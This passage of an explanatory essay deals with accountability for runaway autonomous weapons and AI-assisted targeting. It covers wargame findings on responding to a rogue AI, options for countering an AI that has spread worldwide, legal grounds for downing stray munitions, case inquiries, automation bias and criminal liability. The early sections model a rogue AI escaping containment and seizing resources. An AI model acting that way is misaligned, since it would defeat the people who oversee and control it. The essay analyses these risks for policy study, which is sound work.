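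The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

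Players in all four runs wanted to shut down suspect machines, but they rated the government's ability to do so as poor. Officials would need to know which machines were in use and get help from their manufacturers, including foreign ones. Some players wanted shutdown switches physically built into machines, in case an attacker had compromised the software. In the two runs that looked back at how to prepare, players also worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

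By the second turn, players in every run wanted to attack the AI, but they weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. They also asked for rules of engagement for this new kind of threat. In two runs, players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, because civilians might also wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

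An exercise like this is useful for finding questions that a government hasn't answered. It cannot show how likely such an attack is, because the designers chose to write one, or whether officials could identify a rogue AI within a week, because the organisers told the players who was responsible. The judgement that shutdown tools are poor deserves some weight, since some of the players had held senior office, but nobody tried to shut anything down. Two-thirds of the players were analysts, and the organisers made small changes to the scenario between runs, so four similar discussions are weaker evidence than four independent tests. The finding about incompatible responses doesn't depend much on who the players were, because a president who prepares for war with China before learning who attacked makes cooperation much harder.

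*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), by one of the exercise's designers, examines the most extreme responses the United States could take alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened humanity. The three options are nuclear explosions high above the Earth that would damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue one.

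Vermeer finds none of these options reliable. A worldwide electromagnetic pulse would probably take hundreds of nuclear detonations, and its effect on shielded computers is uncertain. It would also cripple power grids that people need, and other nuclear states might mistake it for a first strike. An internet shutdown would disrupt essential services and probably leave parts of the network running. Hunter programs are speculative, and their owners could lose control of them as well. He concludes that governments need to plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most.

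The paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so its pessimism doesn't apply to a single weapon. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) consider a single rogue platform "more like an industrial accident" than a catastrophe, because a physical weapon runs out of fuel and ammunition. Military software that attacks computer networks needs neither, and it can copy itself. They want states to research defences against it and keep non-digital backups for essential services. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

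Hijacked machines fall somewhere in between. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk that an attacker could exploit a flaw common to many civilian robots and direct them all at once. The paper does not cover states' own military robots, but an enemy who had stolen the codes for a fleet of munitions could direct them in much the same way. The adversary approach fits this situation best because there is a real adversary. The forces under attack may need to find the hijacker as well as the munitions, since bringing down one munition leaves the hijacker in control of the others.

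### Whether a machine can be an enemy in law

International humanitarian law classifies people as combatants or civilians, and treats weapons as objects that people use. In a war, an opposing army's munition is a military objective because destroying it brings a definite military advantage. Soldiers may shoot it down without knowing whether anybody still controls it, so calling it an enemy gives them no new power.

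The label could still affect an army's duties. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, and most of its detailed precautions apply to attacks. An army shooting at its own stray munition isn't obviously attacking an adversary, so its lawyers could argue that those precautions don't apply. That argument would achieve little, because the protocol also requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. But the argument is harder to make if the army treats the munition as hostile, which is better for civilians under the flight path.

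Between states at peace, the right to respond to a runaway weapon with force depends largely on whether what the weapon does counts as an armed attack. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Lawyers disagree about whether only states can commit such an attack or armed groups can too, but neither view covers a machine acting on nobody's behalf.

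A state that deliberately sends a munition at its neighbour is the attacker, however autonomous the munition is. The neighbour's claim of self-defence is much weaker if the munition strays there by accident. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks, the gravest uses of force, from lesser incidents such as a frontier clash. In the 2003 Oil Platforms case, the United States defended its strikes on Iranian platforms partly by pointing to a missile and mines that had hit ships. One point against this defence, in the court's view, was that nothing showed anyone had aimed them specifically at the United States. Lawyers still argue about how far this makes intention a requirement for an armed attack. If intention is required, a strike by a munition that has escaped its owner's control will generally not qualify.

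An officer in the neighbouring state who sees a munition cross the border on radar can't tell whether it has malfunctioned or is the start of a war. The court also treated the necessity of self-defence as an objective question, so a state that sincerely guesses wrong may still have broken the law. The neighbour therefore has good reason to do no more than destroy the munition until it knows more, since that is much easier to justify than a strike on the base that launched it.

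The neighbour doesn't need to show an armed attack before bringing down a weapon over its own land. States control their own airspace, and the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation prohibits flying military or pilotless aircraft over another state without its permission. The neighbour therefore has good grounds to bring down an unauthorised uncrewed weapon, as long as it takes care to protect the people below.

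Elsewhere it needs another justification, and over the high seas the most promising is necessity. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the state whose rights are affected. The commission's examples include the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground outside British waters in 1967 and that Britain bombed to limit the oil spill. A runaway munition over the sea is a similar hazard, and its owner probably has no essential interest in keeping it in the air.

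If the weapon is over a third country, the safe course is to get that country's consent before shooting it down. Lawyers dispute whether necessity can ever justify using force on another state's territory, and necessity can't excuse aggression. This question didn't arise with the Reaper because an American pilot shot it down before it reached Tajikistan.

A state also can't plead necessity if it contributed to the situation, which matters when jamming is involved. If the neighbour's own jammers cut the munition's link, and this contributed substantially to the munition's escape, the neighbour could lose the plea even though its people were in danger. It might still be entitled on other grounds to shoot the munition down over its own land, but its jamming would be part of any later dispute.

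### Speed, escalation and the owner's excuse

The main advantage of the adversary approach is that a commander can decide whether to fire without first deciding who is at fault. The decision depends on where the weapon is, what it may do and who is underneath it. It can't wait for an inquiry into the software, which might take two years, when the munition might be in the air for less than an hour. The approach also makes forces prepare by finding radars that can detect small munitions, choosing interceptors that are suitable for use over a town, and agreeing who calls whom. The crews in 1956 learned in the middle of an emergency that their automatic firing system didn't work in a turn, which a rehearsal could have revealed.

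However, shooting at a runaway weapon can hurt people it would have missed, and can make a malfunction look like a battle. Interceptor missiles near a border may alarm a neighbouring country that hasn't seen the munition they are chasing. Calling the weapon an "adversary" could make this worse if it leads officers to suspect an enemy behind every fault. RAND's game showed how much depends on whether players guess that they are seeing a fault or an enemy. An army can reduce the danger by telling neighbouring countries what it is shooting at, but only once it has identified the target.

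Another objection is that treating the weapon as an adversary lets its owners escape blame. If a minister announces that forces have destroyed a hostile machine, the public may hear that the army defended them and overlook who built and launched it. Calling the weapon hostile can also have practical effects. Many property insurance policies exclude damage from war or hostile acts, so people whose property it damaged could have trouble claiming. Officials may classify the records of a military engagement more readily than those of an accident, and destroying the weapon may also destroy the best evidence against the army.

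Treating the weapon as an adversary does not release its owner from legal responsibility. The munition was tested, approved, configured and launched before anyone called it hostile, and calling it hostile does not change how those things were done. Similarly, a chemical company with an emergency plan for leaks is still responsible for letting a tank rust. Whether the launching state is responsible for the harm depends on the rules for attributing conduct to states. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, even a successful plea of necessity does not settle whether the state owes compensation for material loss.

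The known incidents offer only limited support for the claim that owners escape accountability in practice. After the 1956 shoot-down attempt, a Los Angeles County supervisor promised a detailed investigation, as the Los Angeles Times recalled. The Americans announced an investigation in 2009, and Ukraine corrected its story in 2023. Only Russia, in 2024, stayed silent. But these cases all became public, and an owner who successfully passed off its weapon as the enemy's wouldn't appear among them. They also involved little or no reported harm to people, which makes a mistake easier to admit. The chief of staff's first statement in Kyiv shows how easily an official can blame an enemy, though he may have believed it at the time.

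Blaming the weapon is more tempting when it seems to make its own decisions. Nobody would have believed the Navy if it had blamed the Hellcat, but a maker whose software picks targets can say that the software "went rogue", and some people will accept that as a complete explanation. Armies can guard against this by separating the job of fighting the weapon from the job of investigating it. The officers fighting it need to know only that it is dangerous. Investigators should start with the launch record and treat the word "hostile" only as a description of the emergency.

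### Minutes 30 to 42

In the test case, the approach has 12 minutes to work. The first problem is that the brigade may not know those 12 minutes have started, because jamming has cut the link and the operators can't see which of the 40 munitions have stopped at minute 30. If the runaway is then still inside the 10 km by 10 km square and flies at 100 km an hour, it could be anywhere within about 380 square kilometres by minute 33, and about 2,160 square kilometres by minute 42. Each minute of delay makes it harder to find and adds to the number of people who need a warning.

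The brigade should therefore start responding when the link fails, not when the time limit expires. The operator on watch can report the jamming immediately, and air-defence controllers can start tracking any munitions they can see. A munition is a runaway if it is still moving after minute 30 or crosses the boundary before then. If the munitions are too small for radar to detect, the brigade knows only that it launched 40 and can't account for them.

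The brigade could warn every town in reach after every jammed launch, but the value of these warnings depends on how often the shut-off fails. If one shut-off in 1,000 fails, independently of the others, about 24 out of 25 warnings will be needless, and people may stop taking cover. If one in ten fails, more than 98% of the warnings will be justified, but an army shouldn't launch a munition with such an unreliable shut-off. A radar track solves much of this problem because it lets the brigade warn one market instead of a whole district. Traders who get an alert at minute 34 have eight minutes to clear the stalls.

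If the market is in enemy-held territory, the warning is politically harder to give, because the brigade would have to tell its opponent that it has lost control of a weapon and roughly where the weapon is going. But the brigade owes civilians there the same care as civilians anywhere else, and the opponent may have the only guns within range of the weapon. A message through an existing military channel, or an open broadcast if there is none, would be better than silence. If the market is in a neutral country, the brigade needs to warn that country's government immediately, since its forces decide what happens over their own land.

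The best time to shoot is while the munition is over the fields between the square and the market. H is still low then, because nobody knows that the munition will kill six people, but there is hardly anyone below for the debris to hit. Over the market, H and the risk from debris both rise. If the munition has begun its dive and will probably kill six, an interceptor with an even chance of success would save three on average, so firing could be right even at some risk to the crowd. That assumes the gunners can see what is happening and have an interceptor that won't scatter explosives over the stalls the way the rockets did over Palmdale. If they have only something like those rockets, they should probably hold their fire and devote all their effort to the warning.

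A reliable shut-off, like those that mine law already requires, would have spared them the choice. Interception is a poor substitute because it requires a radar and a suitable weapon in the right place, and a quick decision, all within 12 minutes. If the gunners shoot the munition down over a field at minute 38, the six people live and there may be no victims to demand an explanation. But the weapon has still exceeded its time and area limits, its maker has never tested it under jamming, and the army may have more of the same model in storage. The brigade should open the same investigation as if the munition had reached the market.

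## Investigating what the weapon did and how much its operators decided

Suppose nobody shoots the munition down, and it kills the six people at the market. Investigators have to reconstruct 42 minutes of flight from a crater, some fragments and the brigade's files. They need to find out whether the weapon was choosing its own targets at the time, what it sensed, who set its limits, who could have stopped it, and whether anyone could have foreseen the failure. It makes sense to start with the first question, because if a person steered the weapon into the market, most of the questions about software no longer matter.

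### The records investigators need

Investigators can establish whether a weapon was autonomous on a particular day from the log of its mode settings together with its communications log, which shows whether anyone still had a working link to it. A sales brochure isn't enough, because many weapons have several modes.

To learn what the weapon sensed, investigators need its camera frames or radar returns, the label its software gave each object (such as "truck") and the confidence score for each label. A munition usually destroys these recordings when it explodes, and in the test case the jamming would have stopped it from sending a copy. But the brigade launched 40 munitions, and any that came down intact may still contain recordings, which would show whether that munition also flew past minute 30 or misclassified civilian objects as targets. Investigators can also photograph the market from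 the air and run the pictures through an identical copy of the software.

The commander's order and the settings loaded before launch show who set the limits. Investigators should also compare those settings with the settings at the end of the flight to check whether they changed. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* reports that in April 2026 the chair of the CCW expert group asked states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters.

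Investigators can use console logs, voice recordings and the duty roster to help work out who could have intervened. For each person, they need to establish what that person could see, whether they had the authority to act, and how many seconds they had. An operator who pressed abort at minute 41, when the link was dead, did all they could.

Whether the failure was foreseeable depends on what people knew before the strike, so the useful records are reports of trials and earlier malfunctions, the maker's warnings and any complaints from crews. In the test case, investigators would naturally start with the missing jamming trials. Courts decide how much foresight makes someone a criminal.

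### How an inquiry can fail

The weapon may be gone because it exploded or because its owner destroyed it, as Russia apparently did with its stray S-70 drone. An army can partly make up for this by recording a digital fingerprint of the software and settings at launch and giving it to someone outside the unit. Investigators would then notice if anyone later swapped the files.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Recordings reveal what a sensor can and cannot see, so an army has a legitimate reason to classify them, and the maker may treat its software as a trade secret. Investigators with the right clearance can examine both, but the families have to trust what the investigators tell them. The US Air Force partly addresses this by running two inquiries after serious accidents. In the first, it promises witnesses confidentiality so that they will speak frankly about safety. It produces a public report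 from the second.

Even with every recording, investigators may not understand why the software produced a particular label. A neural network arrives at a label through millions of numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to a reason. Investigators can replay the images, check that they get the same label, and then alter the images to see what changes it. If the software stops labeling a market stall as a truck when they remove the awning, they know the awning contributed to the mistake, but they may still not know why training had that effect. If the software continued to learn after launch, the version that made the mistake may no longer exist.

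An opaque model mainly makes it harder to determine what the weapon detected and why it reacted as it did. Investigators can still find out who set the time limit without understanding the neural network.

### Patriot missiles in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the battery's crew thought they were under attack.

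The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The crew also lacked a full connection to their headquarters, where people could see more of the airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

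On 2 April, another Patriot unit killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in his F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the system displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, without a separate order to fire.

In the Tornado shootdown, a crew decided to fire because of a false label, while in White's case, someone changed a setting and the machine then fired automatically. "A human was in the loop" could describe either case, so investigators need the mode log and the exact sequence of orders.

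The failures were at least partly foreseeable. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that earlier tests had exposed problems with how the system classified aircraft, and that the Army had neither fixed them properly nor trained crews to handle them. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more control. Neither shootdown appears to have led to a court-martial.

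### South Africa, Libya and Gaza

On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun at a South African army training ground swung round and fired along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than a dozen. No prosecution appears to have followed. According to South African press reports, the military inquiry found that a small pin had sheared while the crew was operating the gun manually. Early press coverage had blamed a computer fault, and the accident still appears in lists of robots that have killed people. If the inquiry was right, better rules for targeting software would not have prevented the deaths. The lesson to draw from the accident therefore depends on whether the gun was operating autonomously at the time.

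The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from Libya. In March 2021, the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya reported that government-allied forces had hunted retreating fighters the year before with drones and with autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition. The panel said the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to their operators. It did not say how many people the Kargu-2 killed, if any, or publish evidence of whether it was operating autonomously. Later that year, the head of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, said the weapon could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

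The panel's report leaves open whether a Kargu-2 chose a target by itself. A munition without a link may be searching for a target or homing in on one an operator chose before the link dropped. Investigators would need the mode log or an intact munition with its memory to find out which, and neither is public. No one is known to have faced consequences for using the Kargu-2 there.

An inquiry can go much faster when people control every shot. On 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone crew struck three cars in Gaza, one after another, killing seven workers from the food charity World Central Kitchen. Four days later, the Israeli military announced that its officers had mistaken the passengers for gunmen, partly because someone took a bag for a weapon. The attackers had not received details of the charity's agreed route and could not see its logo on the car roofs in the dark. The military found that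 the strikes broke its rules, dismissed a colonel and a major, and reprimanded three senior commanders.

The World Central Kitchen case is probably the best-documented recent one from Gaza or Ukraine in which a military published findings and disciplined officers it identified by rank. The weapon was not autonomous. Investigators had drone video and could ask the officers what they thought they were seeing, which would be impossible with a munition. But they were investigating their own army, and World Central Kitchen asked for an independent inquiry. The investigation was quick partly for political reasons, since most of the dead were foreigners whose governments were demanding answers.

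### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American targeting data still listed it as a naval facility.

The inquiry's report remains secret. Admiral Brad Cooper, whose Central Command carried out the strike, ordered the investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command. The investigators submitted their work in April, according to *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in the Los Angeles Times. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that a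 preliminary review had found by early March that American forces were likely responsible, and that Democratic senators demanded the full findings in July. By mid-October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report at least until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. News coverage up to early December does not appear to mention the report's release or anyone being disciplined.

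Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from unnamed officials. In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the same building several more times without correcting the entry. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a second Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that as the war approached, the administration wanted a huge opening attack, which cut the time for checking targets. It also reports that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from such a team reviewed the site.

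The military was also using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines more than 150 data sources and helps staff prepare target lists. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the staff's work from hours to minutes, and that some staff expected its AI to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company built a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

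No published finding establishes that AI helped cause the strike. The claim of over-reliance deserves some weight because it comes from people directly involved in the inquiry, but nobody outside the inquiry can check it against the report. There is no good evidence for the stronger claim that a machine chose the school and attacked it by itself. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* also distinguishes between these claims. People had approved the target the Tomahawks hit, and the false database entry was years old. Staff using the same database without AI might well have listed the school too, although they would have had more chances to notice the playground.

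The Minab case shows why an inquiry needs to trace data as well as orders. The operators who launched the missiles probably had little chance of spotting the mistake. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission's conclusions are not binding, and it can't compel the Pentagon to show who relied on which information.

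### Measuring the operator's share

An inquiry may establish that a person approved an attack but not how much the approval mattered. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that officers in Gaza had used a program called Lavender to identify suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts examine each target independently. If the officer's account is right, his approval added very little to each decision.

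Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have tried to put a number on this. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a foregone conclusion has an entropy of zero. In their weapon example, Y is the machine's classification of an object (target or not) and X is the operator's choice to attack or hold fire. The operator has the final word, so X also determines what the weapon does. The human share is

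Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X).

The top of the first fraction, H(X | Y), is the uncertainty left about the operator's choice once we know what the machine recommended. The share is zero if the recommendation lets us predict the choice perfectly, and 100% if it gives no information about the choice.

For a simplified example, suppose that the machine recommends attacking half the time and holding fire half the time, and that the operator follows 95% of each kind of recommendation. The operator's choices then also split evenly, so H(X) is one bit. The uncertainty that remains is

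H(X | Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits,

which makes the operator's share about 29%. If the operator follows the machine 99% of the time, it falls to about 8%.

The share also depends on the machine's mix of recommendations. If the machine recommends attacking nine times out of ten, and the operator still follows 95% of each kind of recommendation, the share rises to about 49%. The operator is no more independent than before, but because most decisions are now attacks, there is less uncertainty to explain, and the same few departures account for more of it. Investigators therefore can't compare two operators by these percentages unless their machines made a similar mix of recommendations.

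Douer and Meyer calculated how much an ideally rational operator would contribute. In their main example, the human share fell below 20% once the machine was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, and it was close to zero when the machine was three times as good. Their model ignores time, so it leaves out the problem of supervisors who react too slowly and gives the same result whether the operator must approve an attack or can only veto it. In their later laboratory experiments, the model's predictions correlated strongly with how much people actually contributed, although people who were bad at the task relied too little on machines that were better than they were.

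The score doesn't measure whether the operator decided well. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin gets 100%, and one who always does the opposite of what it recommends gets zero, because that choice is perfectly predictable too. An operator who checks every recommendation and finds nearly all of them correct may get the same low score as one who checks nothing.

ResQu doesn't measure guilt either, so an 8% share of the information doesn't mean 8% of the blame. The number is an average over many decisions and doesn't show what happened in one strike. It also leaves out the commander who ordered the mission and the engineers who designed the machine. In the test case, the operators' share of the attack on the market is zero because nothing they chose after the link failed could affect the munition, even though people had decided to launch it. ResQu is therefore more useful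 before an accident, as a warning that an operator's job may be a formality.

### Why operators go along with the machine

Operators follow machines partly because the machines are usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine too much, by accepting its wrong answers or missing problems it doesn't flag.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator, and some had help from a computer that was reliable but not perfect. When the computer failed to point out an event, students using it responded correctly only about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When it recommended something that accurate gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time. If the officials' account of Minab is right, staff there made an error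 like the first kind, because they assumed the data was sound when Maven didn't flag a problem.

Professionals do better, but wrong suggestions still mislead them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced readers chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. The radiologists could see the scans themselves, so they had more independent evidence than many weapon operators have.

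Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a much larger group on a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. After answering, some people received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI, which was described as having been tested more thoroughly or less thoroughly. They could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people did so and asked how much they knew about AI.

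People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. Whether people switched their answers also depended on how hard the pictures were, whether the adviser was described as highly competent, and how confident people were in themselves. The findings on knowledge suggest that a short course on AI could make an operator too trusting. But the researchers didn't assign knowledge at random, so people who knew more may have differed in other ways. The participants were ordinary adults looking at pictures, and no lives depended on their answers.

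None of these experiments can show that a particular operator was biased on a particular day. Investigators can look for signs of bias by checking how often the operator had overruled the machine before, how long each decision took, and whether the operator opened any other source. The army could also slip known false targets into exercises and count how many its operators catch. If most operators miss the same false targets, it makes little sense to treat one operator's mistake as a personal failing.

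The experiments also bear on foreseeability. Researchers have documented automation bias for decades, and NDTV reports that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 warns against over-reliance on AI output. An army that gives operators a few seconds to check a recommendation can't reasonably claim that it couldn't foresee them approving a bad one.

### The nearest person tends to get the blame

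Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a highly automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control. Elish says the operator protects the system and the organisations behind it by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

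One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. Many people blamed them for the accident, although the designers had given them a misleading light. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which killed 228 people. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. They made a serious mistake, but the airline and the manufacturer had helped create the conditions for it.

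Elish's evidence comes from detailed case studies, so it shows how blame can move towards an operator but not how often it does. A later case fits her argument well. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the backup driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had reportedly been watching a video and so was not blameless, but Uber had designed a job that consisted mostly of watching a car drive itself.

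The weapon incidents fit this pattern less well. With weapons, the more common problem so far may be that nobody bears visible consequences, perhaps because armies protect their own people and hold the evidence. The crews who fired the Patriots appear to have escaped punishment, the South African inquiry reportedly traced the deaths to a pin, and nobody has publicly answered for what happened in Minab. Israel, however, dismissed two fairly senior officers over the aid convoy. If public pressure forces an army to name someone, an operator with a recorded abort button is easier to name than an official who signed a test report three years earlier, so operators could start to take the blame.

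In the test case, that person is the operator on watch, whom the console camera may have filmed as the munition flew towards the market. Investigators who begin with that footage will probably spend their first week on whether the operator pressed abort soon enough, even though pressing it made no difference once the jamming began. They should begin with the approval and the launch order, and turn to the operator only after establishing what an operator could still have done.

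## Prosecuting commanders and operators

Investigators may be able to prove that the brigade commander launched 40 munitions that nobody had tested under jamming, and that one of them killed six people. A prosecutor then has to show that those facts amount to a crime, which usually means proving an act by the accused, a causal link between the act and the deaths, and the required state of mind (mens rea). When the lawyer Marta Bo wrote *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* in 2025, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or any other AI targeting system.

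The International Criminal Court (ICC) would probably not try this case. Its founding treaty, the 1998 Rome Statute, mainly covers crimes by nationals of member states or on their territory, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members. The court also concentrates on war crimes that form part of a plan or happen on a large scale. A military court in the commander's own country is more likely to try the case. The Rome Statute's definitions still matter there because many states have copied them into national law, but military courts can usually also apply ordinary offences such as negligent homicide.

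### The act and its link to the deaths

Article 25 of the Rome Statute limits the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction to natural persons, so its prosecutor cannot charge a weapon or a company. The article also sets out the grounds on which a person can be held liable, including for committing a crime alone, with others or through another person, for ordering it, and for helping someone else commit it.

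The commander's obvious act is the launch, but the war crime of attacking civilians requires an attack directed against them, and the commander directed this one at a 10 km square. Paola Gaeta, a legal scholar whom Bo cites, questions whether an attack that results from a system's failure is the commander's act. One reply is that a gunner whose shell goes astray has still fired it. That seems right, but even if the launch was the attack, the deaths at the market may be an unintended effect of attacking the square, and the court still has to decide what the commander meant to attack.

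Operators are harder to connect to an act, because supervising a weapon consists mostly of not intervening. Bo therefore expects prosecutors to rely more on omissions. Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches, its most serious violations, that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act. The Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions, though it does include command responsibility. An operator who watched a munition dive at a school bus and didn't press a working abort button might therefore be easier to convict in some national courts than at the International Criminal Court.

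Causation is easier to prove against the commander than against anyone else. Without the launch, the six people would be alive. The defence would point to the enemy's jammer and the failed shut-off as intervening events, but courts often ask whether such events were foreseeable, and enemy jamming is. Bo warns that a causation test may be impossible if the AI is a black box. This is a serious problem for a case against an engineer, but a prosecutor doesn't have to explain how the AI works to show that the munition would not have been launched without the commander's order.

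A charge based on carelessness needs a closer link between the decision and the deaths, because the careless part of the decision must have caused them. Suppose the munition flew on because of a faulty clock that had nothing to do with jamming. Jamming trials might not have revealed the fault, so launching without them may have made no difference.

To convict a commander of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove mens rea even when the causal link is clear. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that this is especially difficult when the machine's behaviour was unpredictable.

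### What the commander has to have intended or known

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires both intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends conduct if they mean to engage in it, and intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

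For example, an officer might blow up a bus to kill one enemy general, knowing that 20 commuters are also on board. The officer may regret their deaths but still intends them under Article 30, because nobody could expect them to survive.

Awareness of a risk is not enough to establish intent at the ICC. In 2007, a panel of its judges accepted that a person who foresaw a possible crime and reconciled themselves to it had the necessary intent. Another panel rejected this reading in 2009, pointing to the word "will" in the court's statute, and in 2014 the appeal judges settled on virtual certainty as the standard. A commander who thinks civilian deaths are quite likely therefore lacks the necessary intent. The one-in-three risk of a wrongful attack that the maker's trials could not rule out is also far below that standard.

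Large launches complicate the question of what a commander knew. If each munition has a one in ten chance of making a wrongful attack, a launch of 40 will almost certainly produce at least one. A prosecutor could argue that a commander who knew those odds knew civilians would die, even if nobody could predict which munition would kill them. The defence would reply that any general who fights for long enough is certain to kill some civilians by mistake, and that courts do not convict generals for that alone. The prosecutor's argument is stronger for a single launch than for a whole war, because the commander could have refused to launch. But it depends on the commander knowing the failure rate, and in the test case nobody knew the rate under jamming.

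Some war crimes can be even harder to prove. According to Bo, the crime of attacking civilians requires direct intent, so the attacker must have meant to target them. The Rome Statute's separate crime of disproportionate attack requires the attacker to know that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive.

An honest mistake about the target therefore defeats the charge. Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a law professor who advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, gives the example of a soldier who fires at a Red Cross ambulance because he genuinely believes it is a tank. The soldier is not guilty of a war crime, even if his belief was grossly negligent.

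### Recklessness and carelessness

Additional Protocol I has a lower standard for some of the same conduct. Making civilians the object of attack is a grave breach if it is done "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. The Red Cross commentary on the protocol says "wilfully" covers recklessness, meaning accepting the possibility of a result without being certain of it, but not ordinary negligence. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this reading in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo.

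Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* applies a similar test to autonomous weapons. If such a system is simply a weapon, the person who deploys it is criminally liable only if they intended civilian harm, or foresaw that such harm was reasonably likely and used the weapon anyway.

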